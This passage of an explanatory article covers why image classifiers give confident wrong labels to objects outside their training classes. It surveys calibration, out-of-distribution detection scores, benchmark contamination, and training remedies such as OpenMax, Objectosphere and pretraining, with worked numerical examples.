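An average doesn't show how many wrong labels are nearly certain. The 43.8% for OpenImage-O could mean that every picture got about 44%, or that one in ten got 95% and the rest about 38%. At most 49% of the pictures could have got 90% or higher, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 43.8%.

Tang and colleagues plot the full distributions of confidence but don't report what share of predictions falls above any given level. They describe a "long tail" of overconfident predictions from standard networks trained on small images, even for pictures that clearly belong to none of the training classes.

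The best-known examples of such errors on full-sized photographs are in ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 out-of-set images. Hendrycks and colleagues made it by removing the 1,000 known classes from the larger ImageNet-22K collection. They kept pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, then chose clear ones by hand. The network labelled a picture of a photosphere, the visible surface of a star, as "jellyfish" with 99% confidence.

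These pictures also mislead networks that were not used to choose them. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed them with ordinary pictures of known classes and ranked them all by each network's confidence. They scored each ranking by AUPR, which reaches 100% if every out-of-set picture gets lower confidence than every known one. A random ranking would score about 17%. The ResNet-50 scored 16%, a larger ResNet-152 scored 18%, and a vision transformer from 2020 scored 25%. So the errors come at least partly from something these networks share.

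ImageNet-O doesn't show how common such errors are, because the researchers threw away the pictures that the network didn't confidently mislabel and don't report how many there were. The 2,000 pictures they kept came from a pool of about 13 million, so the network confidently mislabeled at least one in about 6,500. The true share could be far higher, because the researchers also rejected unclear pictures and didn't need to find every confident error.

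The geometry of confidence helps explain how these errors can occur even though average confidence is lower. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that confidence condenses a whole feature vector into one number. In the transformer ViT-B/16, the vector has 768 entries. For any given picture, small changes to the vector affect confidence along only one direction. Small changes along the 767 directions at right angles to it have almost no effect. An object's features can therefore differ from those of every known class in many respects without lowering the confidence much. Shin and Kim studied mistakes on known classes, but the same geometry applies to a photosphere.

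A familiar object can also hide an unfamiliar one in the same image because, as Dietterich and Guyer note, it supplies all the usual features and keeps the highest logit high. This may have happened with the flying fox and the oranges.

### What calibration promises

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group a classifier's labels by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

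Networks are often overconfident even on known classes. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class network had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images but labeled only 92.4% of them correctly. The ResNet-50 that Tang and colleagues tested on ImageNet was less overconfident, with an average confidence 3.6 percentage points above its accuracy. They report a calibration error of about 2 points, but the error cannot be smaller than that gap, so the true figure is probably nearer 4.

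None of the labels can be correct on out-of-set images, so accuracy is zero and the calibration error equals the average confidence. For the same ResNet-50, this error was between 36 and 48 points on the five collections. No softmax classifier with 1,000 classes could be perfectly calibrated on such images, because its confidence can't fall below 0.1%.

The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, T. This doesn't change the label, but a T above 1 lowers the confidence. Developers choose T using images of known classes, so the procedure doesn't ensure that T suits an unfamiliar image like the pendant.

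With only two classes, lowering confidence from 98.1% to 92.4% would take a T of about 1.6. The same T would lower a wrong label's confidence from 99.9% only to 98.8%. It also wouldn't stop the growth in confidence described by Hein and colleagues' theorem, since a large enough α offsets any fixed T.

Calibration can fail even when the correct label is one of the classifier's classes. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using only people aged 18 to 59. When the network was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people outside that age range as about people within it. Temperature scaling reduced such confident errors in their tests, so it helps somewhat beyond the images used to choose T. But they deliberately left out images with no correct label, such as a pizza shown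 to a classifier of cats and dogs.

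## Can the network's own signals show that a picture is outside its classes?

A network can label a picture of a star's surface "jellyfish" with 99% confidence, so high confidence does not prove that a picture belongs to a known class. To compute that percentage, the network first computes a feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, and then 1,000 logits. Some combination of these might separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones better than the percentage does.

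Researchers have proposed many such combinations. Each one reduces the numbers to a single score, and the detector rejects a picture whose score falls below a threshold. The detector doesn't change the network, so a developer can add one to a finished classifier, though some scores require the feature vectors of the training photographs.

### Scores from the logits

Bitterwolf and colleagues give formulas for the most common scores, the simplest of which is confidence. It works to some extent because networks are usually less confident about unfamiliar pictures, but the softmax used to compute it discards the overall level of the logits.

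Two other scores keep that level. The maximum logit is simply the highest of the 1,000 logits, before softmax. The energy score is the natural logarithm of the total that softmax divides by:

E = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

The largest logits dominate this total. A little algebra links the three scores:

ln(confidence) = maximum logit − E

Confidence therefore measures only the gap between the maximum logit and the energy. The table gives all three scores for the invented pendant, first with logits of 9 for bolo tie, 7 for necklace, 6 for chain and 0 for the rest, and then with every logit lowered by 5.

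| Score | Original logits | Every logit 5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Maximum logit | 9 | 4 |
| Energy | 9.27 | 4.27 |

With an energy threshold of 6, the detector would accept the pendant in the first case and reject it in the second, which no confidence threshold could do. But the usual training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so whether unfamiliar pictures have lower logits depends on the network.

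### Scores from the feature vector

The Mahalanobis distance compares a picture's feature vector f with the average vector of each class's training photographs, μₖ:

dₖ² = (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies within classes and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot. The detector's score is the smallest distance to any of the 1,000 class averages, with a minus sign so that familiar pictures score higher.

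In the two-feature example from earlier, the pendant's feature vector was (3, 2). Suppose the average is (5, 2) for bolo ties and (3, 4) for necklaces, so that the pendant is 2 units from each. Suppose also that the features are uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then 2²/4 = 1 for bolo tie and 2²/0.25 = 16 for necklace. If the features follow bell curves, about 95% of bolo ties have a squared distance below 6 from their average, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would accept the pendant as familiar.

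The nearest-neighbour score does without averages and bell curves. The program scales each feature vector to length 1 and finds the distance from the picture to its 1,000th nearest training photograph:

score = −‖f/‖f‖ − g‖

Here g is the scaled vector of that photograph. A class has about 1,280 training photographs, so a picture scores well only if it lies close to enough training photographs to make up most of a class.

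ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, looks for features in unusual directions. Most of the variation among training photographs lies along a limited number of directions in feature space. For ResNet-50, ViM takes the 1,000 directions with the most variation and measures how much of a picture's vector, after a fixed shift, lies outside them. The length of this remainder, multiplied by a constant that brings it to the usual scale of the highest logit, becomes an extra logit, v. The score is minus the softmax probability of that logit:

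p = exp(v) / [exp(v) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

This is close to the missing "none of these" answer, and it needs no photographs of unknown objects. The extra class would get 68% and outscore "bolo tie" if the pendant's remainder gave v = 10, but it would get under 4% if the remainder gave v = 6. A pendant made entirely of familiar features would probably have a small remainder.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

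A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar pictures but also more pictures of known classes. The false acceptance rate is therefore always measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class pictures.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 20 photographs of known classes and four out-of-set pictures. Of the known photographs, one scores 2, nine score 6 and ten score 10. The out-of-set pictures score 1, 4, 7 and 8. Accepting scores of 6 or higher admits 19 of the 20 known photographs. It also admits the out-of-set pictures that score 7 and 8, so the false acceptance rate is 50%.

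The AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one known and one out-of-set picture in which the known picture scores higher, with ties counting as half. The 20 known photographs and four out-of-set pictures here form 80 pairs. All 20 known photographs score higher than the picture with a score of 1, 19 score higher than the one with a score of 4, and ten score higher than each of the other two. That makes 59 pairs out of 80, or an AUROC of 74%. A detector can therefore have an AUROC well above the 50% expected from guessing and still let half of the unfamiliar pictures through.

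### Test pictures that showed known classes

Both measures depend on the out-of-set test pictures really being out-of-set. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each commonly used collection. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found known classes in 59.5% of the Places sample, 57.0% of Species, 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures and 20.2% of ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O, with 4.9%, and a set of iNaturalist plants, with 2.5%, were nearly free of them.

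Sometimes a whole category overlapped with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a picture happened to contain a known object. For example, pictures in the Textures category "striped" often show zebras.

A detector is right to accept a picture of a zebra if zebras are a known class, but the test counts this as a mistake. Better networks are penalised more because they recognise more of the known objects in the test pictures. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole at the roadside. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so the test counted it as correctly rejecting the picture. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the known objects would still have a false acceptance rate of about 57% on Places and 19% on ImageNet-O.

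When a test collection is contaminated with known classes, a low false acceptance rate can mean that the detector is wrongly rejecting pictures of those classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on a strong transformer, EVA02-L, and the best one had a false acceptance rate of 25.3% on Places. If 59.5% of all the Places pictures show a known class, that detector must have rejected about half or more of those pictures. The contamination also affects the confidence figures given earlier, because part of ResNet-50's 48% average confidence on Places probably belonged to correct labels.

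Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem. They inspected every picture themselves, with a transformer's five most likely labels displayed to remind them of the 1,000 classes. They removed a picture if an object from a known class was even partly visible or if they weren't sure. They also avoided anything that matched even one of a class's synonyms. Sumatran orangutans, for instance, could not count as out-of-set because they match the name "orangutan", although that class also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species. The team chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, so average results on it apply to this selection and not to unknown objects in general.

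### Which score works depends on the network

The table gives average false acceptance rates on NINCO for two CNNs and a vision transformer.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72.4% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| Maximum logit | 74.3% | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Energy | 77.9% | 43.3% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.9% | 49.6% | 27.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.9% | 51.8% | 62.7% |
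| ViM | 78.6% | 41.5% | 32.6% |

For ResNet-50, none of the more elaborate scores in the table beat plain confidence. The best score Bitterwolf and colleagues found for this network compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the directions of the class averages, and it still accepted 62.1%. The Mahalanobis distance gave the table's best result with the transformer and its worst with ResNet-50.

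Transformers aren't necessarily better at this in general. For versions of these two networks that weren't first trained on ImageNet-21k, the best detector tested accepted 58.6% for ConvNeXt-B and 57.1% for ViT-B.

### Blank pictures that pass as familiar

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial pictures, such as plain colours, stripes and noise, each with 400 pictures. A detector failed a set if it accepted more than 10% of the pictures. These should be easy to reject, and they matter in practice because a covered lens or a broken camera can produce a blank picture.

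With ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey picture. With ViT-B, the Mahalanobis distance rejected them all, but ViM accepted every white picture and 46% of the grey ones. Plain confidence rejected all of these pictures with both networks. The Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed on more than one of the 17 sets with at least 21 of the 26 networks.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced these failures to the length of the feature vectors. A picture with little variation often produces small values throughout the network, which make its feature vector short. In many networks, pictures with short vectors get small Mahalanobis distances whatever they show. The formula assumes that all classes vary by the same amount, but some classes have much longer and more variable vectors than others. The shared Σ therefore overstates the variation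 within classes that have short vectors, and a blank picture can fall within their range.

Earlier, Kang and colleagues found that unusual pictures tend to produce smaller features, which lowers confidence. Smaller features can therefore help a detector based on confidence catch these pictures, but make one based on the Mahalanobis distance miss them. Müller and Hein add that out-of-set pictures don't produce smaller features in every network. A symbol on a white page is mostly blank, so a Mahalanobis detector might miss it for the same reason, although the 17 sets did not include symbols.

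Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, Σ and the distances, so that only its direction counts. For SwinV2-B, a transformer, this lowered the false acceptance rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. When they repeated the artificial tests on three networks, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 sets, and the new version failed on none.

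Averaged over 44 networks and five test collections, the false acceptance rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for plain confidence. It rose for only three networks, including an ordinary ResNet-50, where it went from 49.5% to 52.0%, still much lower than the 72.0% for confidence. For another ResNet-50, trained with a different loss, it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. A detector's results on one ResNet-50 are therefore a poor guide to its results on another that was trained differently.

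### New classes or just new styles?

A detector can separate two collections of photographs by differences in their style or source, without responding to the objects in them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that much of the apparent progress over the classifier's plain confidence score came from detecting such differences.

To reduce such differences, they took their out-of-set pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, which has the same origin as the 1,000 known classes. They removed every class above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy, as well as classes that people confuse with known ones, such as violas, which look like violins. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies these inconsistently. After about 26 hours of checking by hand, they had 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

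They then compared these pictures with ImageNet-R, whose paintings and sculptures show known classes in unfamiliar styles. They divided each collection into 100 groups by each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K picture, measured with a separate network's features. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. Zooming a photograph of an ostrich also left its label unchanged but sharply lowered its ViM score relative to the out-of-set pictures.

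Across nine detectors and 13 networks, Yang and colleagues found that newer detectors were only slightly better than plain confidence at picking out pictures from new classes. Their gains on older tests came mostly from known-class pictures that the network had mislabelled. Confidence is often low for these pictures, so a confidence detector rejects many of them, which a test for new classes counts as errors. The newer detectors gave them higher scores and so accepted more of them. This improves the test result but doesn't help a user who wants to avoid wrong labels.

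These findings predate Müller and Hein's correction. The collection also contains no living things, so it can't show how detectors handle cases like fur seals and sea lions. But the findings are a reason to be careful with the NINCO results. NINCO's pictures come from sources such as iNaturalist and Flickr, so part of a detector's success on them may come from differences in how people took or chose the photographs.

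### The best figures so far

Müller and Hein tested the corrected Mahalanobis distance on two strong networks. It falsely accepted 18.4% of NINCO images with ConvNeXtV2-L, a large CNN, and 18.6% with EVA02-L, a transformer. Plain confidence falsely accepted 38.7% and 29.0%, so the corrected distance helped the CNN more.

Rozumnyi and colleagues give more recent figures for EVA02-L, choosing the best of 21 detectors for each collection.

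| Out-of-set pictures | False acceptance, EVA02-L |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because a developer has to choose a detector before seeing how it performs. Still, the 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD indicates that strong networks can detect most new objects even when the photographs come from a similar source.

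The last row covers very close lookalikes. Because these are mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, a difference in source can't help the detector. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The 65% therefore applies to unusually hard cases, not to unknown objects in general. On the same pictures, the lowest false acceptance rate was 80.2% for ResNet-50, 69.2% for ConvNeXt-B and 69.0% for a ViT-B. The lowest rate for any network trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%, with DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion weights.

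In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 18 detectors on older and smaller networks. Their near pictures came from NINCO and SSB-hard, and their far pictures from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives false acceptance rates for seven of the detectors.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66% | 51% | 82% | 52% |
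| Maximum logit | 68% | 38% | 92% | 79% |
| Energy | 69% | 38% | 93% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85% | 63% | 66% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance, vectors scaled to length 1 | 69% | 20% | 66% | 25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74% | 34% | 71% | 32% |
| ViM | 71% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

For far pictures, the best scores cut false acceptance by at least half compared with confidence, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance does worse than confidence on ResNet-50, and the maximum logit and energy scores do worse on ViT-B/16. For near pictures, no score in the table beats confidence on ResNet-50. The energy score worked badly on this ViT-B/16 but well on Bitterwolf and colleagues' ViT-B, presumably because the two models were trained differently.

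Contamination makes the near figures look worse than they are. If the 41.6% figure for SSB-hard is right, a perfect detector would score about 40% on that collection and 0% on NINCO. The average would be 20%, still far below the 66% rate.

### Why near pictures are harder

According to Shin and Kim, far pictures are easier to detect than near ones because they mostly fail to activate the features typical of the predicted class. Near pictures activate those features about as strongly as real members of the class do. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that new objects get low logits because they lack familiar features. On that view, a pendant with a cord and a shiny clasp-like ornament is hard to detect as unfamiliar because it has all the features of a bolo tie.

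The remaining differences may be in the proportions among those features, and Shin and Kim designed a further score, PLUS, to measure them. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions chosen from 6,144. For each class, they select the 16 directions that its training photographs use most. PLUS is the squared Mahalanobis distance between an image and the class's average within those 16 directions, using that class's own covariance matrix. They put PLUS and an existing detector's score on a common scale and add them, giving PLUS half the weight.

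Adding PLUS raised the AUROC for near pictures in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. The improvement depended on the choice of directions, since 16 random ones brought none. But detectors that were already good gained little. With the scaled Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose from 74.7% to 78.2% on ResNet-50 and from 79.9% to 81.1% on ViT-B/16. In the main comparison, which also included the transformer Swin-T, every combination accepted at least 60.8% of the near pictures.

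All these feature scores start from a single vector per picture, which ResNet-50 computes by averaging over 49 positions. *Catalyst* (2026) uses information beyond this vector and reports consistent improvements over recent detectors.

### What confidence leaves out

CANARY, another detector by Shin and Kim, uses the directions in feature space along which small changes have almost no effect on confidence. In ViT-B/16, these are 767 of the 768 directions (see the previous section). The last layer's 1,000 logits can preserve everything in the 768 features, but calculating confidence reduces the logits to one number.

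Shin and Kim tried many distances and found that most added little to confidence because they also measured how clearly the picture fits one class better than the others. To remove this overlap, they use only correctly labelled training photographs to find the 512 directions along which the photographs vary most, and discard those directions. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 directions, and a picture's residual is the part of its vector that lies along them.

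CANARY then measures the distance from the picture's residual to the 100th nearest residual among training photographs of the predicted class. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class in respects that barely affect confidence. Finally, it combines this with the confidence:

S = w ln(sₘ) + (1 − w) ln(sᵣ)

Here sₘ is the share of correctly labelled validation pictures whose confidence score is no higher than this picture's, and sᵣ is the share whose residual distance is larger. Shin and Kim chose w separately for each network. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always counted for more than residual distance.

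Suppose the pendant's 76% confidence gives sₘ = 0.30, and w = 0.8. With a typical residual (sᵣ = 0.5), the pendant would score −1.10. If only 2% of the correctly labelled pictures had a more unusual residual, it would score −1.75. A threshold between these scores would reject the pendant only in the second case, even though its confidence is the same in both.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY only on pictures of known classes, not on out-of-set images. Blur, noise, an unusual style or a difficult scene made the pictures harder to recognise, and the task was to rank correct labels above wrong ones. CANARY did at least as well as plain confidence on the main measure of ranking in 382 of 385 comparisons, which covered five networks and 77 kinds of altered or difficult pictures.

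The gains were consistent but small. The average AUROC rose from 85.4% to 85.5% for ViT-B/16, from 85.3% to 85.8% for ConvNeXt-B and from 83.2% to 84.1% for the CNN EfficientNet-B4. Gains were larger for networks whose confidence was initially less reliable.

A score that is good at catching such mistakes may not be good at detecting unknown objects. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is one of the better scores for detecting out-of-set pictures with ViT-B/16, but in the same tests its AUROC for catching mistakes was only 42%, which is worse than guessing. CANARY might have the opposite weakness. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't catch a picture whose features are typical of the wrong class, because such a picture has an ordinary residual. Going by their account of near pictures, a pendant that closely resembles a bolo tie could well have such features.

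## Do different training or newer models remove the problem?

Developers can change the network itself instead of adding a detector to a finished one. They can give it an "unknown" output, train it on unfamiliar pictures or replace it with a larger model. Several of these changes help the network reject many more unfamiliar pictures, but none removes the problem, and pictures that closely resemble a familiar class are the hardest to reject.

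### Moving part of the score to "unknown"

In 2016, Bendale and Boult proposed OpenMax, which adds an unknown class to a trained network without retraining it. For each class, OpenMax averages the 1,000 logits over the training photographs that the network labelled correctly, then measures how far each photograph's logits are from that average. It fits a Weibull curve, which is commonly used to model extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For a new picture, the curve converts the distance from the class average into a probability, w, that the picture is an outlier for that class.

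OpenMax then moves part of the highest logits to the unknown class. If z₁ is the highest logit, z₂ the second highest and so on, the unknown class gets

z₀ = 0.9 w₁z₁ + 0.8 w₂z₂ + … + 0.1 w₉z₉

Each known class's logit drops by the amount it contributed to the unknown class, and softmax then runs over 1,001 classes instead of 1,000. The invented pendant had logits of 9 for bolo tie, 7 for necklace and 6 for chain. If w is 0.1 for all three, bolo tie still has a probability of 66% and the unknown class has 0.1%. If w is 0.5, the unknown class has 86%. The program also rejects a picture if the highest probability is below a threshold.

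Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 validation pictures, 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that the contest organisers had dropped before 2012. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 pictures correctly than the best threshold on plain confidence. It was much better at rejecting fooling images than photographs of new classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, but a fooling image usually raises only the logit of the class it was made for, so its list of logits lies far from the average for that class.

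Photographs of similar objects don't have this weakness. AlexNet labelled a subway train "streetcar" with 52% confidence, and OpenMax raised that to 64%, presumably because it reduced the rival classes' logits more. OpenMax also rejected a mushroom that the plain network had labelled correctly with 99.9% confidence. The test was somewhat unfair to both methods, since Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known classes in 26.9% of a sample from those 360 classes. One of the 360 was "organ pipe", although "organ" is a known class.

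### A class for everything else

A more direct remedy is to train the network with an extra class for pictures that show none of the known classes. Object detection programs commonly have one, called the background class. The extra class needs its own training pictures, called negatives, and no developer can collect examples of everything outside the known classes.

The last layer also limits what one extra class can cover. The boundaries between classes are flat, so if two feature vectors fall in the background class, every vector on the straight line between them does too. Suppose a network with two features places keyboards at (6, 0) and pendants at (0, 6), and assigns both to the background class. It then assigns anything at (3, 3) to that class as well, even if it places bolo ties there. The network therefore has to learn features that group all unfamiliar objects, however little they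 have in common, with no familiar class between them.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed training networks to have low confidence on negatives instead of adding an extra class for them. This general approach is known as outlier exposure.

### Training for low confidence

For known classes, the first of their two losses is ordinary cross-entropy. For a negative, the Entropic Open-Set loss is

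J = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C) / C

where C is the number of known classes. The loss is smallest when every class gets the same probability, 1/C. If the pendant with the logits above were a negative, the nudge to each logit would be 0.001 minus that class's probability. That is −0.763 for bolo tie, −0.102 for necklace and −0.037 for chain, with +0.903 spread over the other 997 classes. Ordinary training always raises the logit of one labelled class, but this loss pulls down whichever classes stand out.

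The second loss, called Objectosphere, adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector, ‖f‖:

- for a picture of a known class, λ × (ξ − ‖f‖)² if the vector is shorter than ξ, and nothing otherwise
- for a negative, λ × ‖f‖²

The developer chooses the minimum length ξ and the weight λ. With λ = 1 and ξ = 5, the penalty for a feature vector of (3, 2), which has a length of 3.6, is 13 if the picture is a negative and 1.9 if it shows a known class. If the last layer has no constants, a vector of length zero gives every class the same logit and therefore the same probability. Ordinary networks already tend to produce shorter vectors for unfamiliar pictures, and this loss increases the difference. In a small digit network, the average length after ordinary training was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar characters. After training with this loss, the averages were 77 and 2.

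Dhamija and colleagues trained that network on the MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as negatives, and tested it on printed letters and on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100's broad groups as negatives, and tested it on the other half and on house numbers. The table gives the share of known-class pictures that each network accepted and labelled correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unfamiliar pictures.

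| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Printed letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Unseen CIFAR-100 groups | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

The Devanagari result is encouraging for invented symbols, because those characters are as new to a digit network as the pendant's symbol is to an ImageNet classifier. The printed letters were a weaker test, since the network had already been trained on handwritten letters as negatives. The gains on the colour photographs were much smaller. Multiplying the confidence by the length of the feature vector raised the last two Objectosphere figures to 43% and 55%, but about half of the known pictures were still lost.

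The results also depended on the choice of negatives. When Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit network with CIFAR photographs as negatives, it did not learn to reject letters, but when they used letters as negatives, it learned to reject CIFAR photographs. The network evidently learns more from negatives that resemble the known classes, so a developer who wants a classifier to reject pendants would do better to train it with photographs of brooches and medals than with random scenery.

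### Classes that were not among the negatives

Results from small images and a few classes may not generalize well to ImageNet. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet's classes, using other subsets as negatives. They then tested the networks on new photographs of the negative classes and on classes absent from training.

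Networks trained with a background class or the Entropic Open-Set loss did better than ordinarily trained networks on the negative classes, but most of that advantage disappeared on the unseen classes. The table gives the share of known-class pictures that each network accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 10% of the pictures of unseen classes.

| Known classes | Negatives | Unseen classes | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set |
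|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals | 55% | 52% | 67% |
| 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 44% | 34% | 48% |
| 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes | 54% | 54% | 57% |

The Entropic Open-Set loss clearly helped only when the unseen classes were far from the known ones. Training with a background class did worse than ordinary training in two of the three tests, perhaps because of how Palechor and colleagues weighted the negative examples. They conclude that such methods are not ready for real-world use, though they had not tuned the settings.

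The results on the mixed classes also show that confidence can fall sharply while rejection improves only slightly. Judging by the paper's figures, the new loss cut average confidence on unseen classes from 77% to 32%. But it also lowered the network's confidence in correct labels, so the share of known pictures that passed the threshold rose by only three percentage points.

The Entropic Open-Set loss helped more at stricter thresholds. In the mixed test, no threshold could limit the ordinary network to accepting 1% of the unseen pictures, because the computer rounded its confidence to 100% for too many of them. A network trained with the loss could meet this limit and still correctly label 30% of the known pictures.

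In the easiest test, stopping training earlier achieved much of the gain without a new loss. Palechor and colleagues chose the stopping point using the network's confidence on known classes and negatives. The ordinary dog network kept 66% of known pictures when training stopped after 20 passes through the data, compared with 55% after 120. That was almost as many as with the new loss, and accuracy with no threshold fell by only about one point. Negatives can therefore help in choosing when to stop, even if the network never trains on them.

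The remedies that use negatives don't show whether a network can recognise something as new without having seen anything outside its classes. The next section addresses that question.

### One yes-or-no answer per class

Softmax makes the classes compete for a fixed total, so another remedy is to give each class its own output. The usual formula is the sigmoid:

pₖ = 1 / [1 + exp(−zₖ)]

Each sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs need not add up to 1. If the pendant's logits all fell by 12, softmax would still give bolo tie 76%, but the sigmoid output for that class would drop from 99.99% to 5%. A classifier with sigmoid outputs can therefore reject all 1,000 classes.

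Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't teach a classifier when to reject all 1,000 classes. Each photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999, so none is a negative example for all 1,000. The output for "bolo tie" learns to reject Windsor ties and beagles, but it may still accept a pendant with a cord and a shiny clasp.

Bendale and Boult tried a related method, training a separate linear classifier for each class on AlexNet's logits. They scored it by F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method labels most known pictures correctly and makes few errors on the rest. The separate classifiers scored 0.407, and OpenMax scored 0.595. This is weak evidence against yes-or-no outputs in general, because AlexNet had learned its features with softmax.

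### Larger training collections

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared networks trained only on ImageNet-1K with networks of the same or a similar design that were first pretrained, meaning trained on the classes of a larger collection, ImageNet-21k. The table gives false acceptance rates on NINCO for plain confidence and for the best of 11 detector scores.

| Network | Confidence, ImageNet-1K only | Confidence, pretrained | Best score, ImageNet-1K only | Best score, pretrained |
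|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 69.5% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 69.9% | 51.1% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| DeiT3-B (transformer) | 67.3% | 61.8% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 64.7% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| BiT (CNN) | 78.8% | 67.8% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-M (CNN) | 65.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 45.4% |

Pretraining helped every network in the table, but the choice between a CNN and a transformer made no consistent difference. Without pretraining, the best scores were all between 54% and 64%, close to an ordinary ResNet-50's 62%.

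The benefit of pretraining seems to come mostly from better features in general, rather than from the networks having already learned some of NINCO's supposedly unknown classes, such as doughnuts and fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues separated the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k from those that don't, and found that the benefit was much the same for both groups.

More data and higher accuracy don't always help. An EfficientNet-B7 trained using 300 million additional photographs was more accurate on ImageNet than the version trained without them (86.8% against 84.9%), but its best false acceptance rate was slightly worse (55.7% against 53.7%). ViT-B networks that first learned to match pictures with text, and then trained on ImageNet-1K, were slightly more accurate than the ViT-B in the table, but their best false acceptance rate was 49%, against 27.5%.

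These networks date from 2023 or earlier. The best results since then are below 20% on NINCO, but even the strongest networks still accept most of the close lookalikes that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected. One of those networks, DINOv3, learned from pictures without labels (self-supervised training) before it learned the ImageNet labels, so that method has not solved the hardest cases either. Since ResNet-50, networks have improved much less on lookalikes than on NINCO's more varied objects.

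### Choosing from a list of names

CLIP and similar models seem to avoid fixed classes. They learn from captioned pictures, using one network to turn a picture into a vector and another to do the same for text. To classify a picture, a program gives the model a list of names, such as "dog" and "bolo tie", and returns the name whose vector is most similar in direction to the picture's. A user can add "pendant" to the list without retraining the model.

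The list of labels is still finite, though. The text vectors work like the rows of weights in an ordinary last layer, and one of them is always the most similar to the image's vector. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, call this the closed-set assumption of such models. The training images may have included thousands of pendants, but the model can't return the label "pendant" if the user hasn't listed it.

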